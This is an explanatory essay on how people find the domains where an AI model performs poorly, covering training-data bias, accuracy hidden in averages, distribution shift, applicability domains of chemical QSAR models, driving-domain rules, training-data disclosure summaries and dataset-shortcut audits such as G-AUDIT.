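# How Practitioners and Users Learn Where an AI Product Will Perform Poorly

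## How training data makes a model better at some cases than others

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, chatbots and tools that estimate a patient's risk of an illness all work this way, and they rarely perform equally well on everything they are used for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls the abilities of current general-purpose systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests, fail at some basic tasks, and do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. A domain is a describable set of cases or conditions of use, such as night-time images or patients under 18. A weak domain is one where the model's error rate is too high for the intended use. People who build, buy or use an AI product need to know its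 weak domains, and much of the difficulty of finding them comes from how models are ordinarily trained and tested.

### Training and testing

Developers train a model on examples, each paired with an answer called a label. For a model that classifies chest X-rays, an example is an image, and its label might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next prediction is a little closer. Language models learn in much the same way from text, with the next word as the label, so nobody has to write the labels by hand.

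Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the training examples. Each example counts equally, so a kind of case that makes up 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in that average. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes the usual result, in which the model learns patterns that hold for the majority and makes wrong predictions for a minority where they don't. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that even in a perfectly representative sample, a group that is 5% of the population will make up only about 5% of the examples, and the model will probably still be less robust for that group.

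A model can also do well on its training examples by memorising them, which doesn't help it with new cases. Developers therefore hold some examples back for testing, typically by splitting one dataset in two and training on the larger part. The model's accuracy is the share of the held-back examples, called the test set, that it gets right. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says this method relies on the hope that the test set will behave like a fresh sample. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource, adds that test data for medical products should be independent of the training data.

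Held-out data split from the same dataset as the training data is only weakly independent of it. The two parts share no cases, but they come from the same hospitals or websites, and the same people labelled them. If the source is lopsided, both parts are lopsided in the same way. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, point out that a model that made no errors on its training data or on held-out data from the same distribution would still reproduce every bias in the dataset.

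### Three forms of data bias

Data bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the cases or outcomes that matter in use. The simplest form is missing cases. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers used to train a generation of image classifiers, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 experiment in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan or India. A test set split off from ImageNet has the same shortage of Indian weddings, so errors on them barely change the score. The gaps are different for language models. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) lists older people, people with low incomes,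 speakers of less-represented languages and people who take little part in digital life as groups that training data tends to cover thinly.

Labels can also be wrong, or can record something other than what the developer cares about. For example, no dataset records who committed crimes, only whom police arrested. Officers make more arrests for the same behaviour where they patrol more heavily, so a model trained to predict arrests will overstate the risk that people in those neighbourhoods pose. Testing won't reveal the problem, because the test labels are also arrests and the overstated predictions count as correct. An American health-care algorithm had a similar flaw because it used patients' costs as a measure of their medical needs. Labelling errors can also be more common in some cases than in others. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts disease labels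 from radiologists' reports less accurately in some languages than in others.

The third form is a misleading correlation, a pattern that holds in the data for reasons unconnected with the task. Suppose nearly every training photograph of a duck has water in it. A model can then score well by recognising water, but it will fail to recognise a duck in a car park. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) collects cases from earlier work in which models relied on image textures, backgrounds, rare words, or traces of clinical habits in medical data. Such a correlation often holds in the test set too, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes, and fails only on data from another source.

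The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague's model for rating job candidates underrates women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and more ratings of the same kind reflect the same prejudice.

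There is some evidence that wrong labels in training data do more harm than missing cases, although people who talk about biased data usually have missing cases in mind. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data of seven datasets and left the test data unchanged. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group, and in others they changed that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They also varied how easily a model could infer a person's group from other information about that person. Removing the group did less harm than the researchers expected from their reading of earlier work, while wrong labels did far more, especially when combined with features that revealed the group.

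Jones and Glocker ran an experiment that helps to explain why. They took eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient attribute such as age, sex or race, and in each they relabelled a quarter of one group's diseased patients as healthy. The damage depended on whether an image reveals which group the patient belongs to. In symbols, the prediction for an image *x* is a blend of the rules for each group *a*:

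p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

If the image makes the group obvious, the last term is close to 1 for one group and 0 for the others, so the model can learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group. If the image reveals little about the group, the model has to use one rule for everybody, and the correctly labelled patients keep that rule roughly right. Jones and Glocker measured how well the group could be predicted from an image, using a score (the AUC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Photographs of the retina scored 0.64 for the patient's sex, and chest X-rays scored as high as 0.99. The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when the score was below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as the score rose.

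I would not stretch these results too far.

Five of the seven datasets that Ceccon and colleagues used are tables of facts about people. In such data, much the same rule may work for everyone, so a model can apply what it learned from other groups to a group missing from its training data. A model can apply much less of what it learned from other languages to a language that barely appears in its training text.

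### What an average hides

Overall accuracy can hide a model's weak cases even when the test set contains them, because it is a weighted average. If a kind of case makes up a share *w* of the test set and the model gets a fraction *a* of those cases right, that kind contributes *w* × *a* to overall accuracy, so the largest groups affect it most.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 medical scans and it reads 9,500 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Of those scans, 400 came from an older type of machine, and the model reads only 240 of them correctly, or 60%. These 400 scans are a slice, which is a subset of the test data that shares a property and on which someone measures performance separately. The model reads 9,260 of the other 9,600 scans correctly, or about 96.5%. The slice makes up 4% of the test set and accounts for 32% of the errors (160 of 500), but it lowers overall accuracy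 by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Now a hospital buys the product, and half of its scans come from the older machine. Accuracy there is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 96.5%, or about 78%. The model is the same, so the drop from 95% comes only from the change in the mix of cases.

| Share of scans from the older machine | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% |
| 4% (the developer's test set) | 95.0% |
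| 18% | 89.9% |
| 50% (the new hospital) | 78.2% |
| 100% | 60.0% |

Real products show the same pattern. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares programs that detect fake news, using a Chinese dataset sorted by topic. One program averages 88.65%, but scores 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. Two others average 91.58% and 91.63%, but the first scores 86.96% on its worst topic and the second scores 89.66% on its own. A buyer who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer either.

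### Distribution shift

The hospital in the example has a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases a model was trained on and the mix it is used on. *Wilds* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying such shifts, distinguishes two kinds. In one, called a subpopulation shift, every domain in use also appeared in training and only the proportions differ. The scanner case is of this kind. If accuracy within each slice holds steady, anyone who knows those accuracies and the local proportions can roughly estimate the model's overall accuracy.

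The other situation is harder because the domains are absent from the training data. One of the *Wilds* datasets contains tissue slides from five hospitals, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and the difference in colour can cause a model to make errors. Another dataset contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from new cameras with different lighting, angles and vegetation. No slice of the developer's test set corresponds to the new place, so there is no figure to reweight. On all ten *Wilds* datasets, standard training gave substantially lower accuracy under the shift than without it, and the special training methods available in 2020 did not close the gap. Data can also shift within one place as patients, diseases and equipment change over the years, which the FDA glossary calls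 data drift.

According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar, although the ranking of models often does. When ImageNet dominated the field, a buyer could have trusted a claim that one image classifier beat another more than either one's score. Rankings of language models are less stable. These models train on huge, barely curated collections of web text, and testers usually cannot tell whether a model has already seen something close to the test questions. Test results before release also seem to overstate how useful general-purpose systems are in practice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

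### Who can see what

The developer, the deployer and the end user each hold part of the information that would reveal a weak domain. The developer trains the model or builds a product on one. The deployer is the organisation that puts the product to use, such as a hospital that buys an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The end user, such as a nurse, a clerk or a member of the public, acts on the output. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between developers and deployers. Its definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, use "provider" for the developer and "instructions for use" for the information a provider gives the deployer about a system's purpose and proper use.

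A developer that trained its own model can inspect the training data, run any test and break down the results by type of case, but it usually knows much less about the cases at each customer's site. Many developers instead build on another company's model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how these firms have limited access to that model and cannot probe it as they would their own.

The deployer, by contrast, has the local cases and may later learn how they turned out, but it seldom sees the training data, which developers have commercial reasons to keep private. Even access to that data would not be enough to show where the model performs poorly. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, treats the model, its data and the logs of its use as separate items that a party may or may not obtain, and describes the logs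 as the main source of information on how a system behaves in practice. The end user usually has none of the three and sees only outputs, one at a time.

In the scanner example, the developer could discover the 60% accuracy by sorting the test scans by machine, but it does not know that half of the hospital's scans come from the older type. The hospital knows which machines it owns but has been told that the model is 95% accurate. Its radiographers get a wrong answer in roughly one case out of five, and they cannot tell that most of the errors come from one machine unless they check the answers and note the machine each time.

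## What counts as knowing where a model will perform poorly

Knowing a weak domain means knowing that the model's error rate on task T in domain D exceeds the tolerance t, the highest error rate acceptable for a given use. For the hospital with two kinds of scanner, T is reading a scan, D is scans from the older machine, and the error rate is 40%, which is more than almost any hospital would accept.

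A claim that a model will perform poorly in some domain is not much use unless it meets four conditions. People must be able to recognise the domain when they use the model, before they know the right answer. The claim must give an error rate, because nobody can compare "worse" with a maximum acceptable rate of 10%. Evidence must support the claim, usually results on test cases from the domain. And someone who knows the claim must be able to act on it, for instance by sending cases from that domain to a person.

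The last test, whether people can act on what they learn, is on the list because people look for weak domains in order to change how they use a product. A finding that reaches only those who can't change anything has the same effect as no finding. The test is still open to dispute, since a radiographer who has learned that two in five readings from the older machine are wrong surely knows something, even with no other machine and no authority to ignore the product.

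### Three warnings about one product

Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags patients who may have sepsis, and the developer warns that "the model may be biased." This warning fails every test because it doesn't specify which patients are affected or how large the bias is, cites no evidence, and gives a nurse no reason to treat one alert differently from another.

The warning "less accurate for children" at least names a domain, though someone still has to decide whether it includes 17-year-olds. It doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be one percentage point or forty. It also compares two groups, whereas a tolerance applies to each group separately. A model that misses 2% of cases in adults and 3% in children is less accurate for children but may be good enough for both. The warning would not apply to a model that misses 40% of cases in both groups. With only this warning, the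 hospital could run its own test, but it could not yet decide whether to switch off the alert on the children's ward.

Now take an invented warning, "31% of cases missed in patients under 18". Every patient record contains an age, so the software or a nurse can tell which patients it covers. The warning gives both the error rate and the kind of error (missed cases, not false alarms). The hospital can act on it by keeping its usual checks for these patients.

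A miss rate alone doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. If a test included 13 children with sepsis and the model missed four, the miss rate is 31%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 13% to 58%. If the model missed 124 out of 400, the rate is still 31%, but the interval narrows to between 27% and 36%. A hospital that tolerates a miss rate of up to 10% could act on either result, because both intervals are entirely above 10%. If it tolerates up to 20%, it would need the larger test to be confident that the model exceeds the limit. The hospital would also want to know where the children were treated, since results from one hospital may not hold at another.

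### Known, suspected and unthought-of

Applying these tests too strictly would exclude useful warnings. A developer whose training data included almost no children has good reason to expect poor results for them, even before measuring the error rate. A suspected weak domain is one that someone can describe and give a reason to worry about, but whose error rate nobody has measured well enough. It becomes a known weak domain if measurement shows that the error rate exceeds the tolerance, and is no longer suspected if measurement shows that it doesn't.

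A model may also perform poorly in domains that nobody has thought of. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses a hypothetical case from earlier work in which a model learns to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. The virus then mutates, and these symptoms become less common among infected people. Someone who knows that the model relies on loss of smell can suspect trouble with new variants before any errors come in. Without that knowledge, they would have no particular reason to test the model on new variants.

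The developer may have measured poor performance in a domain that nobody at the hospital has thought of. The hospital can't benefit from that measurement until the developer shares it, perhaps in a model card (a short document on a model's uses and limits).

An empty list of known weak domains is weak evidence that a model has none. The list could be empty because somebody tested many domains and found no problems, or because nobody tested any. A good list would also include the domains where the model passed, with the number of test cases in each, so readers could tell which was true.

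### The boundary moves with the tolerance

The competence boundary separates the domains where a model is reliable enough for a given use from those where it is not, so the same model can have different boundaries for different uses. Suppose the sepsis alert misses 8% of cases in adults under 65, 12% in older adults and 31% in patients under 18 (invented figures). A hospital that adds the alert while nurses still examine every patient as before may tolerate a miss rate of 35%, because any case the alert catches early is a gain. For this use, all three groups fall inside the boundary. Another hospital stops the routine examinations and relies on the alert. If it tolerates a miss rate of only 10%, older adults and patients under 18 fall outside the boundary.

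The boundary also depends on which errors matter. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether a compound will pass from the blood into the brain, which drug researchers need to know. On 1,562 compounds held back from training, it wrongly rejected 7% of those that enter the brain and wrongly accepted 22% of those that don't. Early in a search for new drugs, a wrong rejection discards a possible medicine, while a wrong acceptance leads only to a laboratory test that the compound fails. If researchers tolerate a rate of up to 10% for the more serious error, the classifier is fit for that first screening. It is unfit for any use in which people would rely on an acceptance without running the laboratory test.

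Chemical regulators have worked with this idea for about twenty years. They use quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict properties such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) explains that no absolute boundary separates a model's reliable predictions from its unreliable ones. If the user draws a narrower boundary, the predictions inside it are more reliable, but fewer chemicals get a usable prediction.

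*Methodological Challenges in the Application of QSAR Models for Chemical Prioritization* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Its model predicts whether pollutants activate a receptor in the body's cells and marks some predictions as unreliable based on its own probabilities. In a comparison with another team's experiments, the model was right on 90% of the unmarked predictions and 72.5% of all predictions. A user who can tolerate errors in 30% of cases can accept every answer, but one who can tolerate only 10% has to discard the marked answers and assess those chemicals another way.

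For this reason the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) asks regulators to repeat their assessment of a model for each new purpose. It gives the example of a model that predicts, with high uncertainty, that 0.09 milligrams of a substance will dissolve in a litre of water. If a legal decision depends on whether the figure is above or below 0.10, the prediction is too uncertain to settle it, but it might be adequate if the limit were 10.

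### Similarity to the training data

Under the OECD's principles for regulatory use, which are guidance and not law, a QSAR model should have a defined applicability domain, meaning the range of chemicals and effects for which it predicts with a given reliability. The simplest domain is a range of values. Suppose a model predicts the narcotic effect of an alcohol from its molecular weight, and its training data covers ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight falls between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all the training chemicals and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

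Most models use several such measurements, called descriptors, and need a way to combine them. A common choice is leverage, which measures how far a new chemical lies from the centre of the training data:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here *x* is the list of the new chemical's descriptors and *X* is a table of the training chemicals' descriptors, with one row for each chemical. Both usually include an extra entry of 1 for the model's constant term. The usual warning threshold is

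h* = 3p/n

where *n* is the number of training chemicals and *p* is the number of descriptors plus one. The leverages of the training chemicals always add up to *p*, so their average is *p*/*n* and the threshold is three times the average.

With a single descriptor, the formula reduces to one that is easy to work out by hand:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

An invented model has ten training chemicals whose descriptor values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The mean is 5.5, the sum of squared deviations from the mean in the denominator is 82.5, and the threshold is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6.

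| New chemical's descriptor value | Leverage | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.10 | Inside |
| 11 | 0.47 | Inside |
| 12 | 0.61 | Outside |

A chemical with a value of 11 counts as inside even though no training chemical had a value above 10. Gaps in the middle of the data cause a worse problem. If the training values were 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, a new chemical at 5.5 would have the lowest possible leverage, even though no training example is close to it. Methods that estimate how densely the training data fills each region can detect such gaps.

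The OECD guidance of 2007 describes a real model that predicts toxicity to fish from one descriptor. The model had 86 training chemicals, so the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 3 × 2/86, or 0.07. Two of the eight chemicals in its test set exceeded that threshold.

Leverage does well on the first test of knowledge, because anyone with the training table can calculate it for a new chemical before learning the right answer. But it measures distance from the training data, not error rate. People have to check for each model whether chemicals far from that data have higher error rates, and the results vary.

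*ERβ-Score* (2026), a model for finding drugs that act on an oestrogen receptor, did much worse on compounds outside the boundary its developers drew. They set the boundary by comparing each compound with the five most similar ones in the training data. The model's F1 score, which takes both misses and false alarms into account and equals 1 for a perfect model, was 0.82 on the 316 test compounds inside the boundary and 0.29 on the 23 outside. An older experiment did not find this drop. In *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability* (2016), a model was right on 72.6% of the 62 test compounds outside the range of its training data and 67.7% of those inside. The outside group is small, so I would read this as no sign of a difference rather than as evidence that unfamiliar compounds are easier.

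A chemical can also be inside the domain and still get a poor prediction. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of how strongly chemicals bind to a protein that carries thyroid hormones in the blood. By the leverage rule, 97.5% of the test chemicals were inside the domain, yet the model accounted for only 58% of the variation in the test results. A user would have learned very little about the likely error from knowing that a chemical was inside the domain. An applicability domain alone gives reason to suspect that a model is weak outside it, but someone still has to measure the errors inside and outside it.

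### Road, weather and time of day

Makers of automated vehicles describe the conditions outside the vehicle instead of the training data. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe the domain, including geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, traffic and other road users.

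An international standard, ISO 34503, covers how to write such a description. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, it calls for objective boundaries and for statements of which conditions the domain includes, excludes or allows only in certain circumstances. Objective boundaries make the domain easier to recognise during use. People can disagree about whether rain is heavy, but a sensor can check whether it exceeds a limit in millimetres per hour, so the vehicle can act without waiting for a person. Some cars, for instance, can detect heavy traffic and turn off their automatic lane changes.

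An operational design domain doesn't specify how well the system works within it. It may include city streets with pedestrians at night without stating how often the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. To address performance, the UN rules rely on a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft also required manufacturers to monitor vehicles on the road and to investigate and report events that affect safety, according to Sidley. Monitoring can uncover conditions that nobody thought to include in the domain.

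At level 5, the highest level of driving automation, the domain has no limits because the vehicle should be able to operate everywhere. iTeh Standards accordingly describes ISO 34503 as mainly applicable to levels 3 and 4. A general-purpose language model is similar to a level 5 vehicle because its developer offers it for almost any task that involves text. A list of the conditions it was built for would therefore exclude very little, and nearly all the areas where it performs poorly would fall within those conditions.

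### Intended use

The intended use of a medical device is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for. It usually covers the medical condition, the patients, the operators and the setting. For example, a chest X-ray model might be intended to help radiologists find pneumonia in adults in hospital. A radiologist can easily tell whether a patient is an adult, and can decline to use the model on a child.

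But an intended use records a decision that the manufacturer could have made for many reasons. The manufacturer may have left children out because the model did badly on them, or because it had no data on them and didn't want to pay for a study. A hospital can't tell which from the statement. Including a group also doesn't show that the model works well for everyone in it. "Adults in hospital" includes patients with metal implants, very obese patients and patients whose scans come from an old machine, and the model could be weak on any of them.

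Ratti and Zuchowski offer a fuller version of the idea, based on drug development. A drug is useful only with information about the dose, the patients and the outcomes to expect, and trials are partly meant to find the limits beyond which it stops helping. A doctor then judges whether a particular patient is within those limits. Ratti and Zuchowski propose that machine learning developers document the circumstances in which a system is reliable, its measured performance, and its intended uses, with evidence that it can serve them.

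The circumstances that define a weak domain also include some that people could easily overlook, such as the users' skills and the computer hardware. If nurses who aren't trained in the interface misread a product's output, use by untrained nurses is a weak domain, even if the model's accuracy on a test set is excellent. Those nurses' beliefs about the product, which researchers call their mental model, can cause further errors.

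### Domains that appear only after the error

Some definitions of a boundary use the model's errors. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* includes a second model, which predicts how a compound divides between the brain and the blood. With 40 descriptors and 740 training compounds, its leverage threshold is 3 × 41/740, or 0.166. The model accounted for 64% of the variation in the measurements for the 199 test compounds inside the applicability domain, and 16% for the 13 outside it.

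This comparison supports the boundary less strongly than it appears to, because it is partly circular. Only nine of the 13 compounds were outside because of their leverage. The other four resembled the training data, and the researchers placed them outside because the predictions for them were badly wrong. Moving the largest errors out of the inside group improves that group's score wherever the boundary lies. The error criterion is also no help with a new compound, because a chemist would have to measure the true value to apply it and would then no longer need the prediction.

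Errors can still lead to a usable domain if someone works out what the failed cases have in common. Many esters, a common class of organic chemicals, have a mild narcotic effect on aquatic life that models predict fairly well. If a halogen atom such as chlorine sits at one particular position in the molecule, the ester reacts with large molecules in the organism and is far more toxic. A model built without data on such esters could badly underestimate their toxicity. Once chemists understand the cause, they can recognize such an ester from its structural formula before anyone runs a prediction. The OECD advises that when a model fails on more than one chemical of this sort, its developers should try to improve the model or write a rule to exclude them.

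Software can do part of this work. *Prediction of human fetal–maternal blood concentration ratio of chemicals* (2020) predicts the ratio for each training chemical with a model trained on all the others, and records the error. An algorithm then looks for structural features that the worst-predicted chemicals share, and turns them into rules for excluding chemicals. The researchers apply these rules to a separate set of test chemicals. *Ensemble learning for predicting ex vivo human placental barrier permeability* (2022) uses a similar procedure, and explains that the rules were drawn from the training data alone to avoid overstating the model's performance.

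The separate test matters because a search through past errors will turn up apparent weaknesses even where there are none. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases of every kind, and someone sorts its results into 100 arbitrary groups of 20 cases. About four of these groups will have an error rate of 25% or more by chance. Someone who looked only at those four could easily invent an explanation for each, but the groups' error rates on new cases would be close to 10%.

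If no information available at the time of use separates a model's failures from its successes within a group of cases, nobody can name a narrower weak domain. The user then has to compare the whole group's error rate with the tolerance and accept or reject the model for all of it, or pay for a further measurement. *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* (2010) distinguishes molecules that are too unlike the training data from molecules that resemble it but behave differently. Chemicals that the body converts into something more toxic can be of the second kind, and the OECD regards them as usually the hardest to identify in advance. For these, the further measurement could be a laboratory test of how the body breaks the chemical down.

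## Inferring weak domains from the training data

A model learns from its training data, so flaws in the data should indicate where the model will fail. Developers trained many skin-cancer classifiers, for example, mostly on pictures of light skin. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, cites a pooled analysis in which such models scored 0.07 lower on dark skin in AUC, a performance measure where 1 is perfect. A buyer could have suspected this weakness from a description of the pictures, without running a test.

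This argument is attractive because it takes little effort, but it depends on four assumptions. The buyer must know what the data contains, and the scarce cases must be the ones the model handles badly. The attributes the dataset records, such as age and sex, must be the ones that affect the model's accuracy, and the labels must be correct. For chatbots, the first difficulty is finding out what the data contains.

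### What developers disclose

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A token is a word or part of one. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute without stopping would take a person more than 50,000 years, so even OpenAI can know its data only through samples, counts and automatic filters. People outside the company have much less information about the data.

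The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for it. But Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 for openness, reported that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index. According to the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new companies,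 such as DeepSeek and xAI.

Enforcement of the EU rule began on 2 August 2026, and many large developers have now filled in the form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers languages in a single sentence, which mentions "strong English coverage" and substantial representation of the EU's official languages and others. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of languages with less text, but it doesn't give the amounts.

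Suppose a company in Seoul wants to know whether a model is likely to perform poorly in Korean. If Korean makes up 1% of 10 trillion training tokens, the model trained on 100 billion Korean tokens, but at 0.01% it trained on only 1 billion. Anthropic's summary is consistent with either share. This is partly because of the form, which requires only a size band (the top one for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens") and a general description of the languages, so a developer can complete it without stating any proportions.

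AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 public summaries of training content by December 2026. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains how the tracker grades summaries, from A+ to F.

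| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Open-source developers get most of the best grades, a pattern that *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, had already described in March. A summary with a good grade may still not help anyone find weak domains, since the researchers care largely about whether copyright holders can learn if a developer used their work. But some omissions hurt both purposes. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes most developers for naming Common Crawl without saying which of its dated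 versions they used, and all of them for not listing the websites they had crawled themselves. An outsider who knew the version could at least count its Korean pages, though not how many remained after the developer filtered them.

### Scarce cases and hard cases

Even full disclosure of the training data would not settle where a model does badly, because gaps in the data often don't lead to poor performance. A rule learned from other cases may fit the missing ones too, as it probably did in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. For example, a model that predicts loan repayment from income and debts may work well in a town that supplied no training examples, if income and debts affect repayment there in the usual way. For the same reason, distance from the training data, which defines the applicability domain of a chemical model, turned out to be an uneven guide to error.

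Developers can also use artificial examples to make up for a shortage of training data. OpenAI's summary mentions doing this for languages, tasks and subjects where specialised data is scarce, but it doesn't name the languages or report how well the method worked. Because of this practice, the amount of text people have written in a language is no longer a reliable guide to how much of it a model has trained on.

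Plentiful data doesn't guarantee good performance either. Women make up a large share of the patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two big American collections of chest X-rays. Yet *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that models tested on these collections missed disease more often in women, as well as in Black patients and younger patients. A shortage of cases doesn't explain the result in women well, but wrong labels might. Jones and Glocker found that false labels do the most harm when an image reveals which group the patient belongs to, and chest X-rays can reveal this almost perfectly.

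Some cases are harder to learn than others. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that languages differ in difficulty even when the training method is identical. So if developers published a table of data volumes by language, readers could not use it to rank the languages by error rate. The table would be more useful for comparing amounts of the same language across models, though only roughly.

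### Models that recognise the clinic

A dataset can record every patient's age, sex and race and still omit whatever is causing the model's errors. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a set of skin-cancer pictures from two clinics, one that mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and one that was a general practice for skin complaints. The clinics used different cameras, and one often put a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth.

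Suppose each clinic supplied 500 pictures, and 400 of the cancer clinic's pictures show a malignant lesion, compared with 100 of the general clinic's. A model that recognised only the camera could call every picture from the cancer clinic malignant and every other picture benign, and it would be right 800 times out of 1,000. It would also score about 80% on a test set split from the same pictures, but it would have no basis for classifying a photograph from a patient's phone.

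Shortcut learning has produced measurable errors. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned to associate malignant lesions with the marks doctors draw on the skin around them, and gave 40% more false positives on pictures with such marks. A breakdown of that model's training data by age, sex and skin colour would not have alerted a buyer to this problem.

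Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, looked for traces of the camera or clinic in a model trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions. They first trained the model to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. Then they froze it and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict the year of the picture from the features the frozen model extracted. The F1 score was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. For the picture's original height it was 0.95, even though the researchers had resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before the model processed it. Resizing removed the height itself, so something associated with it, such as the look of a particular camera, must have survived.

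A model meant to learn about cancer had therefore also retained a good deal of information about where its images came from. This doesn't prove that the model used that information, because a network can retain many details of an image that have little effect on its answer.

### The Johns Hopkins and FDA audit

The same paper, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, presents G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT looks for possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a product on it. It needs the data itself (for example, pictures), the labels, and a list of attributes for each case, which can describe the patient or how a clinic collected the data. It gives each attribute two scores.

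The first score is utility, which measures how much someone could learn about the label from the attribute alone:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here *Y* is the label, *A* is the attribute, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the example of the two clinics, half of the pictures are malignant, so the uncertainty about a picture's label is 1 bit. Knowing the clinic changes the odds from 50:50 to 80:20, which leaves 0.72 bits. The utility of the clinic is the difference, 0.28 bits. If both clinics had the same proportion of cancers, the utility would be zero. The researchers adjust the score for chance and rescale it so that an attribute that fully determines the label gets 1.

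Utility alone is harmless because the model receives the picture, not the list of attributes. The second score, detectability, therefore measures how well a model could infer the attribute from the picture. The researchers split the dataset into parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, apply it to the remaining part, and repeat until every picture has a prediction. They then calculate how much the predictions reveal about the true values.

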